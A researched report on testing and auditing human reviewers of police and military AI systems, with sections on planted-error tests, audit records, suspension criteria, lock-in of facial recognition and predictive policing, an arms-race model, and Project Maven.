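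The system has to intercept a planted match after the reviewer decides, or officers might go looking for the wrong person. In the military, failing to intercept a planted error could kill people. An army might therefore plant errors, such as an old entry for a barracks that is now a clinic, only in exercises. The reviewers would then know that nothing they approved would be attacked, and might be more or less careful than in war. The army could reduce this problem by testing them on long, realistic target lists at wartime speed.

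A person on the loop needs a different test, because the system runs without requiring a decision from her. Testers can have a volunteer whose picture is on the watchlist walk past the camera while they suppress the software's alert. For the officer who watches the munition's video feed, they can add a family to the footage of a recorded flight.

Someone should also test the reviewer and the software together. When American airports bought body scanners that marked suspicious areas on an outline of the passenger, the government measured how well the machines performed but not how well their operators resolved the alarms. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended measuring both together for the next generation of scanners, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. Green suggests running such experiments before adoption, first with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and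 then with the officials who will do the work. A useful experiment compares the software alone, people alone, and people with the software. If people with the software do worse than the software alone, the review is making the decisions less accurate.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that a reviewer catches every planted error. How much this proves depends on how many there were. If she really misses a share m of errors, and her result on one test doesn't affect the next, her chance of catching all of n planted errors is:

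(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 60% chance of catching all of ten planted ones, so a perfect score on ten is weak evidence of a lower miss rate. Her chance of catching all of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a reviewer who misses more would have an even smaller chance. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 planted errors, the chance would be just over 5%, so 59 is the minimum.

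A reviewer who misses one planted error needs a longer test, with 93 planted errors, to support a miss rate below 5%. If she misses two, she needs 124. To show a miss rate below 1%, she would have to catch all of 299.

This standard is hard to meet. Screeners at the airport in the study missed an average of 12% of planted images, and a screener with that miss rate would catch all 59 about once in 1,900 attempts. Testing everyone also takes time. If a border officer checks 48 alerts a day and one in 50 is planted, the officer would need about three months to see 59 planted alerts.

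A force could save time by pooling the results of ten reviewers, but the team's average would hide the weakest reviewer. Individual scores in the Australian passport experiment varied widely. The tester should also fix the number of planted errors in advance, because a force that keeps testing until it gets a perfect run will eventually get one.

A low miss rate on planted errors is evidence about real errors only if the two are equally hard to spot. Measuring the spoil rate requires a separate set of planted correct matches.

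### When reviewers recognise the tests

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images for realism. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to float at an angle above neatly packed clothes, or a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe. Others were technically convincing but absurd, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. When the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a flaw like these, compared with 8% when it had used a bag.

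The researchers think the 88% overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find, because the planted images are probably easier to detect than real threats. An agency can still use the scores to find its weakest reviewers, since screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in a separate certification test.

Staff can also recognise the testers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its checkpoints by sending people through with hidden weapons. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that when an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, officers did worse than in tests run by local TSA staff. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports struggled to find testers the officers would not recognise, and one small airport used new recruits, the National Guard and FBI staff.

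Reviewers could also recognise planted police matches, for example if the matches always arrived at the start of a shift or lacked the usual case number. Testers can check by occasionally asking reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If reviewers guess much better than chance, the scores no longer measure their normal work. It also helps to have an outside body design the tests, to build them from real past errors, and to retire the ones that everybody recognises. TSA replaces images that its officers find too easy.

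If one case in five is a planted error, reviewers will become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, and the measured catch rate will reflect that suspicion. The force can keep the share of planted errors low and wait longer for results, or keep it high permanently and treat the tests as part of the safeguard. If it keeps the share high, the measured catch rate stops being valid once someone switches the tests off. At some American airports, the image projection was off for long periods because it did not work with new X-ray machines. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from it, and TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted them.

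Reviewers also change as they get used to a system. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure. A good result in the first month should therefore not be treated as valid years later or for a new version of the software.

### Records for an outside auditor

An auditor may need to reconstruct, a year later, what the reviewer knew when she decided. Agencies can easily lose this information. For example, an investigation by the digital rights group EFF, reprinted by Techdirt, found that when police draft reports with Axon's software, it is often impossible to tell which parts came from the software and which from the officer. Without that record, nobody can measure how often officers correct the software.

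The table lists the records an auditor would need for each case. The Federation of American Scientists proposes some of these, namely audit trails of every search and outcome, and notes written at the time on why the officer searched and how he interpreted the result.

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original image or data, the software version, the threshold and every candidate with its score | Whether the input was good enough, and whether someone had lowered the threshold |
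| What the reviewer's screen showed, and when | Whether she judged before she saw the system's answer |
| The times at which she opened and closed the case | Whether she had time to examine it, and whether the cap held |
| Each reviewer's first answer, with a time stamp, and any later change | Whether the second reviewer decided independently |
| The independent evidence for and against, with its source and date | Whether it existed before the arrest or attack |
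| Each refusal, and the name and reason of anyone who overruled it | Whether refusals had any effect |
| The final outcome, such as a charge, a release or a damage report | How many errors got past the review |
| Every planted case and its result | Catch and spoil rates for each reviewer |

Auditors need aggregate figures as well as case records. Green wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities, which an auditor can do only by comparing many cases. The federation adds that agencies could publish how many searches they run, how often matches lead to arrests and how often an identification proves wrong. These figures reveal little about any individual suspect, so a police force would struggle to argue that publishing them endangers an investigation. Armies could give the equivalent figures to an inspector with security clearance.

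Detailed logs store sensitive data about people who did nothing wrong, and they may make reviewers feel that their managers are timing them. An agency can reduce the privacy risk by deleting images of people it has cleared after a fixed period, while keeping the times, scores and decisions. The auditor also needs working access to the records, which some British police auditors lacked.

### Findings that should suspend a system

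A test matters only if a bad result has consequences. In 2019, GAO reviewed TSA's covert tests again and observed 26 of them. HSToday reports that TSA had become better at running the tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked. A requirement should therefore state in advance which findings will stop the system, and give someone who does not run the system the power to stop it.

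The same arithmetic gives a threshold for planted errors. Suppose the limit is a 5% miss rate and the test has 59 planted errors. A reviewer who misses none has met the standard. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 5% has less than a 3% chance of missing seven or more, so seven misses are strong evidence that she is over the limit. A result of one to six misses is inconclusive. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which suggests that after an inconclusive result it should run a longer test and add a second reviewer until that test is complete.

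The failure of one reviewer is a reason to retrain or replace her. These findings point to a problem with the whole arrangement and should suspend it:

- Most reviewers fail the test, or the reviewers and the software together do worse than the software alone.
- Police have arrested someone, or a force has attacked a target, without the independent evidence that the rule requires.
- Superiors regularly overrule refusals without giving a reason.
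- The agency has changed the software or its threshold without testing the reviewers again.
- Records are missing, or someone has switched the planted tests off, so that nobody can tell whether the review works.
- Wrong results that get past the review fall much more often on one group of people.

Missing records can justify suspending a system even when no one has shown that it did harm, because without them harm may go undetected, though some agencies will think suspension excessive. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of its alerts. According to the federal regulator's complaint, the company had not tested the software's accuracy and had no procedure for tracking false alerts or what staff did about them, so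 it had no figures on which to base a decision to stop. The regulator eventually banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years.

Suspension can also do harm, because wanted people stay free and soldiers lose a tool they may depend on. An agency can limit the harm by suspending only the use that failed, for example by stopping live alerts but continuing retrospective searches that met the standard. It also needs staff who can do the work without the software, and a contract that lets it switch the software off. The outside auditor, rather than the unit that wants its system back, should decide when the reviewers have passed a new test.

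## How automated policing becomes hard to reverse

An auditor can suspend a police system only if officers can still do the work without it. That tends to get harder the longer they use it, for reasons that economists first studied in products such as keyboards. With software that directs patrols, it also gets harder because the patrols help produce the data used to train the software. But some agencies have dropped systems after years of use, so lock-in is not inevitable.

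### Increasing returns and the Collingridge dilemma

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining everyone was expensive, so the layout outlived the mechanical typewriters it was designed for. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a faster rival layout was poor, and that QWERTY may have survived because it was good enough. By the same reasoning, a police force that keeps its software because nothing better is available is not locked in.

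Arthur traced increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning through use, the advantages of doing what others do, and the expectation that one option will win. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied these ideas to institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), and argued that these effects are often stronger there than in markets. A police force has no competitors, so bad software doesn't put it at risk of losing customers as it might a company. Politicians often leave office before the long-term costs of a decision appear. It is also hard to tell which policy caused a fall in crime, so a poor policy can go undetected for years.

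David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A police force with one camera van can easily stop using it, but will have learned little from a few deployments. After several hundred, the force should know much more, but by then it has trained officers, signed contracts and promised results.

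The effects of a policing technology become known only if somebody records them. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. A country can therefore reach the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology has become hard to change, and still not know whether it was worth adopting.

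### Contracts and data formats

Facial recognition software stores each face as a numerical template, and one supplier's software usually can't read another's templates. A police force that changes supplier therefore has to make new templates from its original photographs, which it can do if it has kept them and its contract lets it export them. This may be a large job. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Officers also have to learn what the new software's match scores mean.

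Replacing the database itself has proved harder. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that the authorities abandoned attempts to modernise it because the work did not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

Changing only the algorithm is possible, but slow. Tests in 2025 showed that a common algorithm for retrospective searches produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces. Biometric Update identifies the planned replacement as one tested in December 2025, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can start to introduce it in 2027. At their current rate, police will have run some 300,000 searches between the December test and the earliest date for the change. This delay concerns replacing one supplier's product, and does not show that police could give up retrospective facial recognition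 altogether, which nobody has proposed.

The government now wants to buy such technology centrally, because it thinks 43 forces waste money by buying separately. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* reports plans to spend more than £26 million on a national facial recognition system. Central buying could bring lower prices and the same accuracy tests for every force. But a single force would also find it harder to leave. If every force used the same product, none could show the others how an alternative performs.

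Suppliers also hold much of the knowledge about how their products work. Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that this forces police and the public to defer to the companies' judgment. A department that can't examine a tool has trouble writing the specification for its replacement.

### Staff and skills

The Metropolitan Police has a unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces who search custody photographs by eye. Its founder, Mike Neville, says AI has stymied its role. According to figures he obtained, which appear in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), the force received 17,760 images of unknown suspects between April 2024 and March 2025 and identified 10,431. Software made 2,126 of these identifications, and people made the other 80%.

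Neville is defending the unit he built, but his figures suggest that the Met did not yet depend on the software. Without it, the force would have lost at most a fifth of its identifications, and fewer if officers could have recognised some of those faces themselves. The figures don't include the hours each method took, which a manager with a tight budget will want to know.

A police force could come to rely more on software without anyone deciding that it should. If managers stop replacing super-recognisers who retire, people will identify fewer suspects each year and the software's share of identifications will rise. A manager who looks only at that share will conclude that the software has become more valuable, although it may be finding exactly as many suspects as before. Rebuilding the unit would take years, because the force would have to find people with the ability and give them practice.

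Ordinary detective work can decline in the same way. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in American jails after facial recognition linked her to a fraud in North Dakota, though she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time. Vagle argues that the police had replaced slow, expensive investigation with quick advice from a computer. The department also admitted relying on a "partner agency" that used AI tools, so a force that drops its own software may still rely on another agency's.

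### Procedures and courts

A police force also adapts its routines to the software's output. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes research by the sociologists Fussey, Davies and Innes, who found that officers using live facial recognition act more like intermediaries. An officer who recognises a wanted man has her own reasons to stop him, but when she responds to an alert, the suspicion begins with the software and she interprets it.

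The legal scholars Yeung and Li argue that an alert alone does not give British police the "reasonable suspicion" they need to detain someone. If courts ruled that it does, forces could write that into their training and forms, and later judgments would cite earlier ones. A defence lawyer would then have to overturn a line of cases as well as question one match. This has not happened in Britain, but the April 2026 judgment already makes adoption easier because other forces can copy a policy that survived a legal challenge.

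Police practice may change little even after a clear defeat in court. In 2012, the High Court ruled that police were unlawfully keeping custody photographs, partly because they treated people who were never convicted the same as those who were. In 2022, the police chief responsible for records management estimated that forces might be holding 19 million images unlawfully. Custody photographs are the main source of facial recognition watchlists. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police has avoided deploying facial recognition because some 300,000 of its custody photographs are overdue for deletion, but other forces have gone ahead. The ruling did not stop police from using the disputed records for a new technology, and every watchlist drawn from those records gives forces another reason to keep them.

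### New uses for installed equipment

Once a police force has paid for live facial recognition cameras, using them for another purpose costs little more than a new watchlist. British police first used vans fitted with the cameras to find people wanted by the police or courts. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers also used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The government now plans to use it for "general immigration enforcement", according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

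Police can also put existing photographs to new uses. They ran more than a thousand facial recognition searches of the passport database in two years, according to Wilding and Boffey's *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. People had supplied those photographs to travel. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* adds that a bill before Parliament would open the way to searches of driving licence photographs.

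Each new use may be sensible. Finding a missing child with a camera that is already there costs little and could save a life. But each use also adds a group of officials who would object to removing the cameras. Suppose a study found that the vans catch very few violent offenders, which was the original reason for using them. A minister who wanted to withdraw the vans would still have to satisfy the immigration department and the officers who monitor sex offenders.

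Facial recognition equipment may also become harder to see. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, writes that he expects facial recognition to move into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. Its withdrawal would then be harder to confirm than that of a van, because a council can't easily check whether somebody has switched off a function inside a thousand ordinary cameras.

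### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols there. The patrols discover crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported, such as drug dealing. Those discoveries go into the record, so later forecasts are based partly on where earlier forecasts led police to patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for district A and another for district B. Each morning, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district it stands for, and put it back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The more crimes a district has on record, the more often police patrol it.

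In the simplest case, both districts have the same true crime rate. The hypothetical run below starts with one recorded crime in each district and assumes that every patrol finds a crime. A lower crime rate would only slow the process down.

| Day | District patrolled | Recorded crimes, A and B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 and 1 | 67% |
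| 2 | A | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 and 2 | 67% |

District A has twice as many recorded crimes after four days only because chance sent the first two patrols there. With this starting point, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, from nearly all in A to nearly all in B. The split settles down because one more ball hardly changes the proportions when the urn holds thousands, and the police never learn that the districts are the same.

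A long record of past incidents makes the outcome less random, but not more accurate. Ensign and colleagues used figures from two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. If an urn model started with those numbers, the share of patrols sent to the first area would almost certainly settle between 58% and 65%, even if the true crime rates were equal. If past over-policing had inflated the 609, the area would continue to be over-policed indefinitely.

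**Slightly unequal districts.** Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. A fair allocation would give B 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4%. The next table uses a simplified version of the loop, with invented rounds of 100 patrols. The software starts with an even split, then divides each round's patrols according to the crimes discovered in the round before.

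| Round | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | B's share of recorded crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 5.0 and 5.5 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 47.6 and 52.4 | 4.8 and 5.8 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 45.2 and 54.8 | 4.5 and 6.0 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 29.8 and 70.2 | 3.0 and 7.7 | 72.2% |
| 25 | 9.2 and 90.8 | 0.9 and 10.0 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.9 and 99.1 | 0.1 and 10.9 | 99.2% |

After the first round, when patrols were evenly divided, the record is accurate. From then on, B's total is higher partly because B has more crime and partly because more officers were there to find it, but the software treats the whole difference as a difference in crime. The urn keeps its old balls, so its mix changes more slowly, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the result is the same. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

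A commander who reviews the patrol map each morning is unlikely to notice the error. By round 25, the record shows ten times as much crime in B, which would seem to justify the map. To catch it, she needs either evidence that does not come from patrols or the number of patrols each district received.

### The correction, and what reported crime does

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some discovered crimes before the data reaches the software. They discard a larger share from districts that police patrol more often. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, they discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B.

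Let *p* be the share of patrols in A, and let the true rates be λ_A and λ_B. Patrols discover crimes in proportion to *p*λ_A in A and (1 − *p*)λ_B in B. Keeping a share (1 − *p*) of the first and *p* of the second gives:

- A: *p*(1 − *p*)λ_A
- B: *p*(1 − *p*)λ_B

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both districts, so the remaining records have the same ratio as the true rates. In the example, 90 patrols in A find 9 crimes and 10 patrols in B find 1.1. After the filter, 0.9 and 0.99 remain, a ratio of 10 to 11. The filter discards most of the data. An agency could get the same ratio by keeping every discovery and dividing each district's total by its share of patrols.

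Residents also report crimes, wherever the patrols are, and these reports greatly weaken the loop when districts are similar. If the software weights reports and discoveries equally, the paper's formula puts 53.6% of patrols in B, compared with the correct 52.4%. The estimated rates of drug crime differ more between the two Oakland areas, and the formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. In the simulations that used discoveries alone, every patrol went to the busier area.

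The correction only filters the data that go into the program, so it needs no access to the program's inner workings. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles used. Without the filter, PredPol's forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct shares but were still very noisy.

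The mathematics depends on the generous assumption that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate in every district. If people in B distrust the police and seldom call them, the reports are distorted too, and the correction may fail.

### The Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial

Lum and Isaac had already shown the loop in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records of drug offences and compared the result with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra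 patrols would discover more crime in the targeted places, the forecasts became even more concentrated.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not use it to direct patrols. PredPol's makers said they did not forecast drug offences because police discover most of them. Burglary and car theft are less exposed to the feedback loop, since victims usually report them.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where officers received patrol maps for these property crimes. Each day's map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) and found no significant difference in the share from each ethnic group. An earlier analysis of the trial had found that the algorithm forecast more crime than the analysts did, and that patrols in the areas it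 marked reduced crime. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, but a randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

The two results are compatible. The trial compared software with analysts who used the same crime records, so a bias in the records would have affected both kinds of map. It also could not isolate a slow drift, because discoveries made under either map went into the shared record. The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not quickly make arrests more unequal, but it leaves open whether patrols would drift over ten years.

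### British facial recognition before a statute

London and South Wales police began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and 2017. No Act of Parliament mentioned the technology, so forces relied on common law, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), someone in Croydon, south London, who wanted to understand the legal basis for the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies.

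The table shows the growth in police use of facial recognition alongside the progress of the law. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Wilding and Boffey, and the 2025 total comes from Liberty Investigates. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports the London scans and the protest, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports the West End plan.

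| Period | Police use | The law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 63 van deployments | No specific statute |
| 2024 | 256 deployments; 4.7 million faces scanned | No specific statute |
| 2025 | 8.6 million faces; fixed cameras in Croydon from October | Ministers promise a framework in July and open a consultation on 4 December |
| January to March 2026 | Home Office announces 40 more vans; 13 of 43 forces in England and Wales use the technology | Consultation closes on 12 February |
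| April to June 2026 | 1.7 million faces in London in the year's first four months; first use at a protest; fixed cameras planned for the West End | High Court upholds the Metropolitan Police policy; the King's Speech promises a bill |
| November 2026 | More forces deploy vans | Government responds to the consultation on 4 November, about six months late |

The Home Office's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), sets out plans for a statute, a code of practice and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Webster noted on 17 November that the government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament, explained how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, or said whether the watchdog would have enough money.

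The consultation said that existing law did not give police enough confidence to use facial recognition at "significantly greater scale", and that the new framework should give them that confidence. Many of the 13,845 responses argued that police use should be exceptional rather than routine. By the time ministers replied, police were scanning millions of faces a year and the government had paid for more vans. Parliament can still set strict limits, but it will have to cut back what forces already do.

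Computer Weekly's *London Assembly member* reports that Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, said it made no sense to announce an expansion during a consultation about the same technology. Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* makes a similar complaint. The government can fairly reply that the High Court found the London policy lawful, about two in three people support police use, and the cameras find dangerous men. One camera led police to a registered sex offender who was alone with a six-year-old girl. A minister who switched the cameras off would have to answer for the next such case. That is a good reason to be careful about withdrawing them, but it would also make withdrawal difficult even if the overall evidence turned out to be weak.

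This evidence does not prove that British police are unable to give up facial recognition. Essex Police paused its deployments in March 2026 over accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Suffolk's force uses a van and software on loan from Bedfordshire, so it could easily stop by returning them. Its three operations in August scanned 82,590 faces and recorded four arrests, two of them in a deployment that produced no alerts. The force scheduled three more operations for November, and no rule required it to justify continuing.

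Scotland can still legislate before its police first use live facial recognition. Its biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, asked ministers to do so in May 2026, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* reports. The justice secretary thought it premature to promise a bill, because police are at least two years from a business case. But Scotland can study the effects in England before it has any facial-recognition vans of its own to withdraw, which considerably eases Collingridge's dilemma.

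### Systems that agencies dropped

Agencies do sometimes abandon such systems, which suggests that lock-in is weaker than the theory can make it sound. In three well-known cases, they did so for different reasons.

Chicago's police began a Strategic Subject List in 2013 to identify people likely to be involved in shootings, and eventually scored several hundred thousand people. RAND, a research institute, studied the first version and found that people on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The department ended the programme in November 2019. In an advisory two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the unreliable scores, poor training and use of arrests that had not led to convictions. He also found that the department had no long-term plan to sustain the models.

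Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, after about nine years. Campaigners had long opposed it, and in 2019 the police commission's inspector general could not determine from the available data whether it reduced crime. But the reason the police chief gave was that the pandemic had left the department short of money.

SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, resembled police systems in that it combined records from several agencies and flagged people for investigation. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

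These agencies could all still do their main job immediately after they stopped using the systems. Chicago's officers did not need a risk score to investigate a shooting, and Los Angeles still had crime analysts who could draw patrol maps. Dutch authorities had used SyRI in only a few neighbourhoods. In each case, someone outside the unit that ran the system had also examined it and either found problems with it or could not establish that it worked. The mechanisms that create lock-in were weak in these cases. A national face database searched hundreds of thousands of times a year would be much harder to give up, so these cases are poor evidence that Britain could stop using retrospective facial recognition as easily.

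The functions of these programs also continued after the programs ended. When Los Angeles dropped PredPol, it announced "data-informed community-focused policing", which still uses crime data to choose places for police attention. In 2023, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, which already sold its own patrol-planning software, took over PredPol's engineers, patents and customers. In the Netherlands, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that officials had kept using an adapted form of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. In 2024, the Dutch parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that lets partnerships of public bodies, including the police, pool and analyse personal data.

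Chicago came closest to giving up the function, because the forecasting tools in its district control rooms covered places rather than named people. A replacement with clearer rules and a court that can inspect it may be better than the original, and some police work needs a way to decide where to look first. But an official's report that a system has been switched off is incomplete, because the same people may still be on a list that another program produces.

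## How automated force becomes hard to reverse

Police in Chicago and Los Angeles could drop their forecasting software without giving a rival any advantage, but an army that puts people back into its decisions has to consider how an enemy might use the extra seconds those decisions take. Trained staff and long contracts help keep military systems in place, as they do police systems. Competition adds to these pressures and can preserve an arrangement that both sides dislike.

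### The competition for speed

Altmann and Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that each side has a reason to remove human steps that both would prefer to keep, because if one side's weapons react at machine speed, the other side loses by waiting for a person's approval.

In an invented example, armies A and B face each other across a river with armed drones. An operator takes 20 seconds to approve a shot, and a drone that needs no approval can strike in 5 seconds. The scores in the table are also invented. A's score comes first, and higher is better.

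| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A removes approval | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes approval, A scores 1 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. A does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore remove it and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by keeping it. The score is low because neither gains an advantage over the other, more people die by mistake, and two automatic systems reacting to each other could start a battle before anyone can stop them.

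Neither army can then restore human approval alone without its payoff falling from 1 to 0. Both are locked in even if the software is cheap to replace and every operator remembers the old procedure.

Reciprocity can change the result if the armies face each other for years. Suppose each keeps approval as long as it believes the other does, and removes it for good once it discovers cheating. A cheater scores 4 a year until the other side finds out and 1 a year after that, while an honest army scores 3 every year. Let *w* be the weight an army gives to next year's score compared with this year's, and *L* the number of years that cheating stays secret. Keeping approval is at least as good as cheating if:

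3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*ᴸ) + *w*ᴸ, which simplifies to *w*ᴸ ≥ 1/3

With a weight of 0.8, honesty is the better strategy if the other side discovers cheating within four years (0.8⁴ is 0.41), but not if discovery takes five (0.8⁵ is 0.33, just under a third). Verification helps by shortening that delay. It cannot help if one surprise attack would decide the war, because the cheater then has no later years to worry about.

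Verification is also difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone's software waits for human approval, and an army could change that setting on the first day of a war. Inspectors might do better by checking what is harder to hide, such as staffing. An army with 10,000 drones in the air and 100 operators is not confirming every target, even if its rules require it to.

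The argument holds only if speed is worth more than the mistakes it causes, which is not always so. Patriot batteries that reacted quickly shot down friendly aircraft, and attacking a building a day later often loses no advantage. If A scored 2 instead of 4 for being the only one to remove approval, it would prefer to keep approval as long as B did. Each army would then need only reassurance that the other would keep approval, and even a pledge that is hard to verify could help.

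Armed forces also remove human steps for reasons unrelated to an enemy's speed. The Pentagon, for example, cut the staff who review strikes for civilian harm, though no adversary forced it to. Armed forces also sometimes give up weapons without a binding promise from their rivals. The United States never ratified the treaty banning landmines but over time stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

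Still, there is some evidence of pressure towards speed. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Guardian, reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If each review took ten minutes, that would require 167 reviewers working at once. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) before the November Review Conference, an Amnesty International official urged states to open treaty negotiations before autonomous weapons become "entrenched in military practice". The payoff table supports her point about timing, because two armies that still require human approval only have to keep requiring it, but once both have dropped it, they have to restore it together.

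### How Maven became a standing programme

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video with software. Google worked on it but announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract, after thousands of its employees protested. The project continued without Google, and Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System.

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record". According to his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, the change will bring the "stable funding and resourcing" that sustained development requires. A programme of record has an established place in the military's long-term budget plans. Once Maven has that place, its supporters no longer have to keep finding money for it, and anyone who opposes it has to persuade someone to cut its funding.

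Congress can still cancel such a programme, so the Reuters report *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, carried by The Business Standard, is a little too strong in saying that the move "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's technology. But Feinberg wanted the change finished by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, a timetable that DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) calls ambitious. He signed the memo after the strike on the school in Minab and about a month before investigators submitted their findings to Centcom. The Pentagon therefore committed itself to the system before it had a full account of what had gone wrong in the system's largest use so far.

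Feinberg's reason is sensible, because a system with uncertain funding is also hard to test and maintain. But each new user makes the system harder to replace. *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, a Czech article from EuroZprávy.cz that relays BBC reporting, says some American allies already use Maven to share intelligence with Washington.

### The dispute with Anthropic

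Anthropic's Claude was built into Maven, so the Pentagon's decision to remove the model tested how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down once the military had it.

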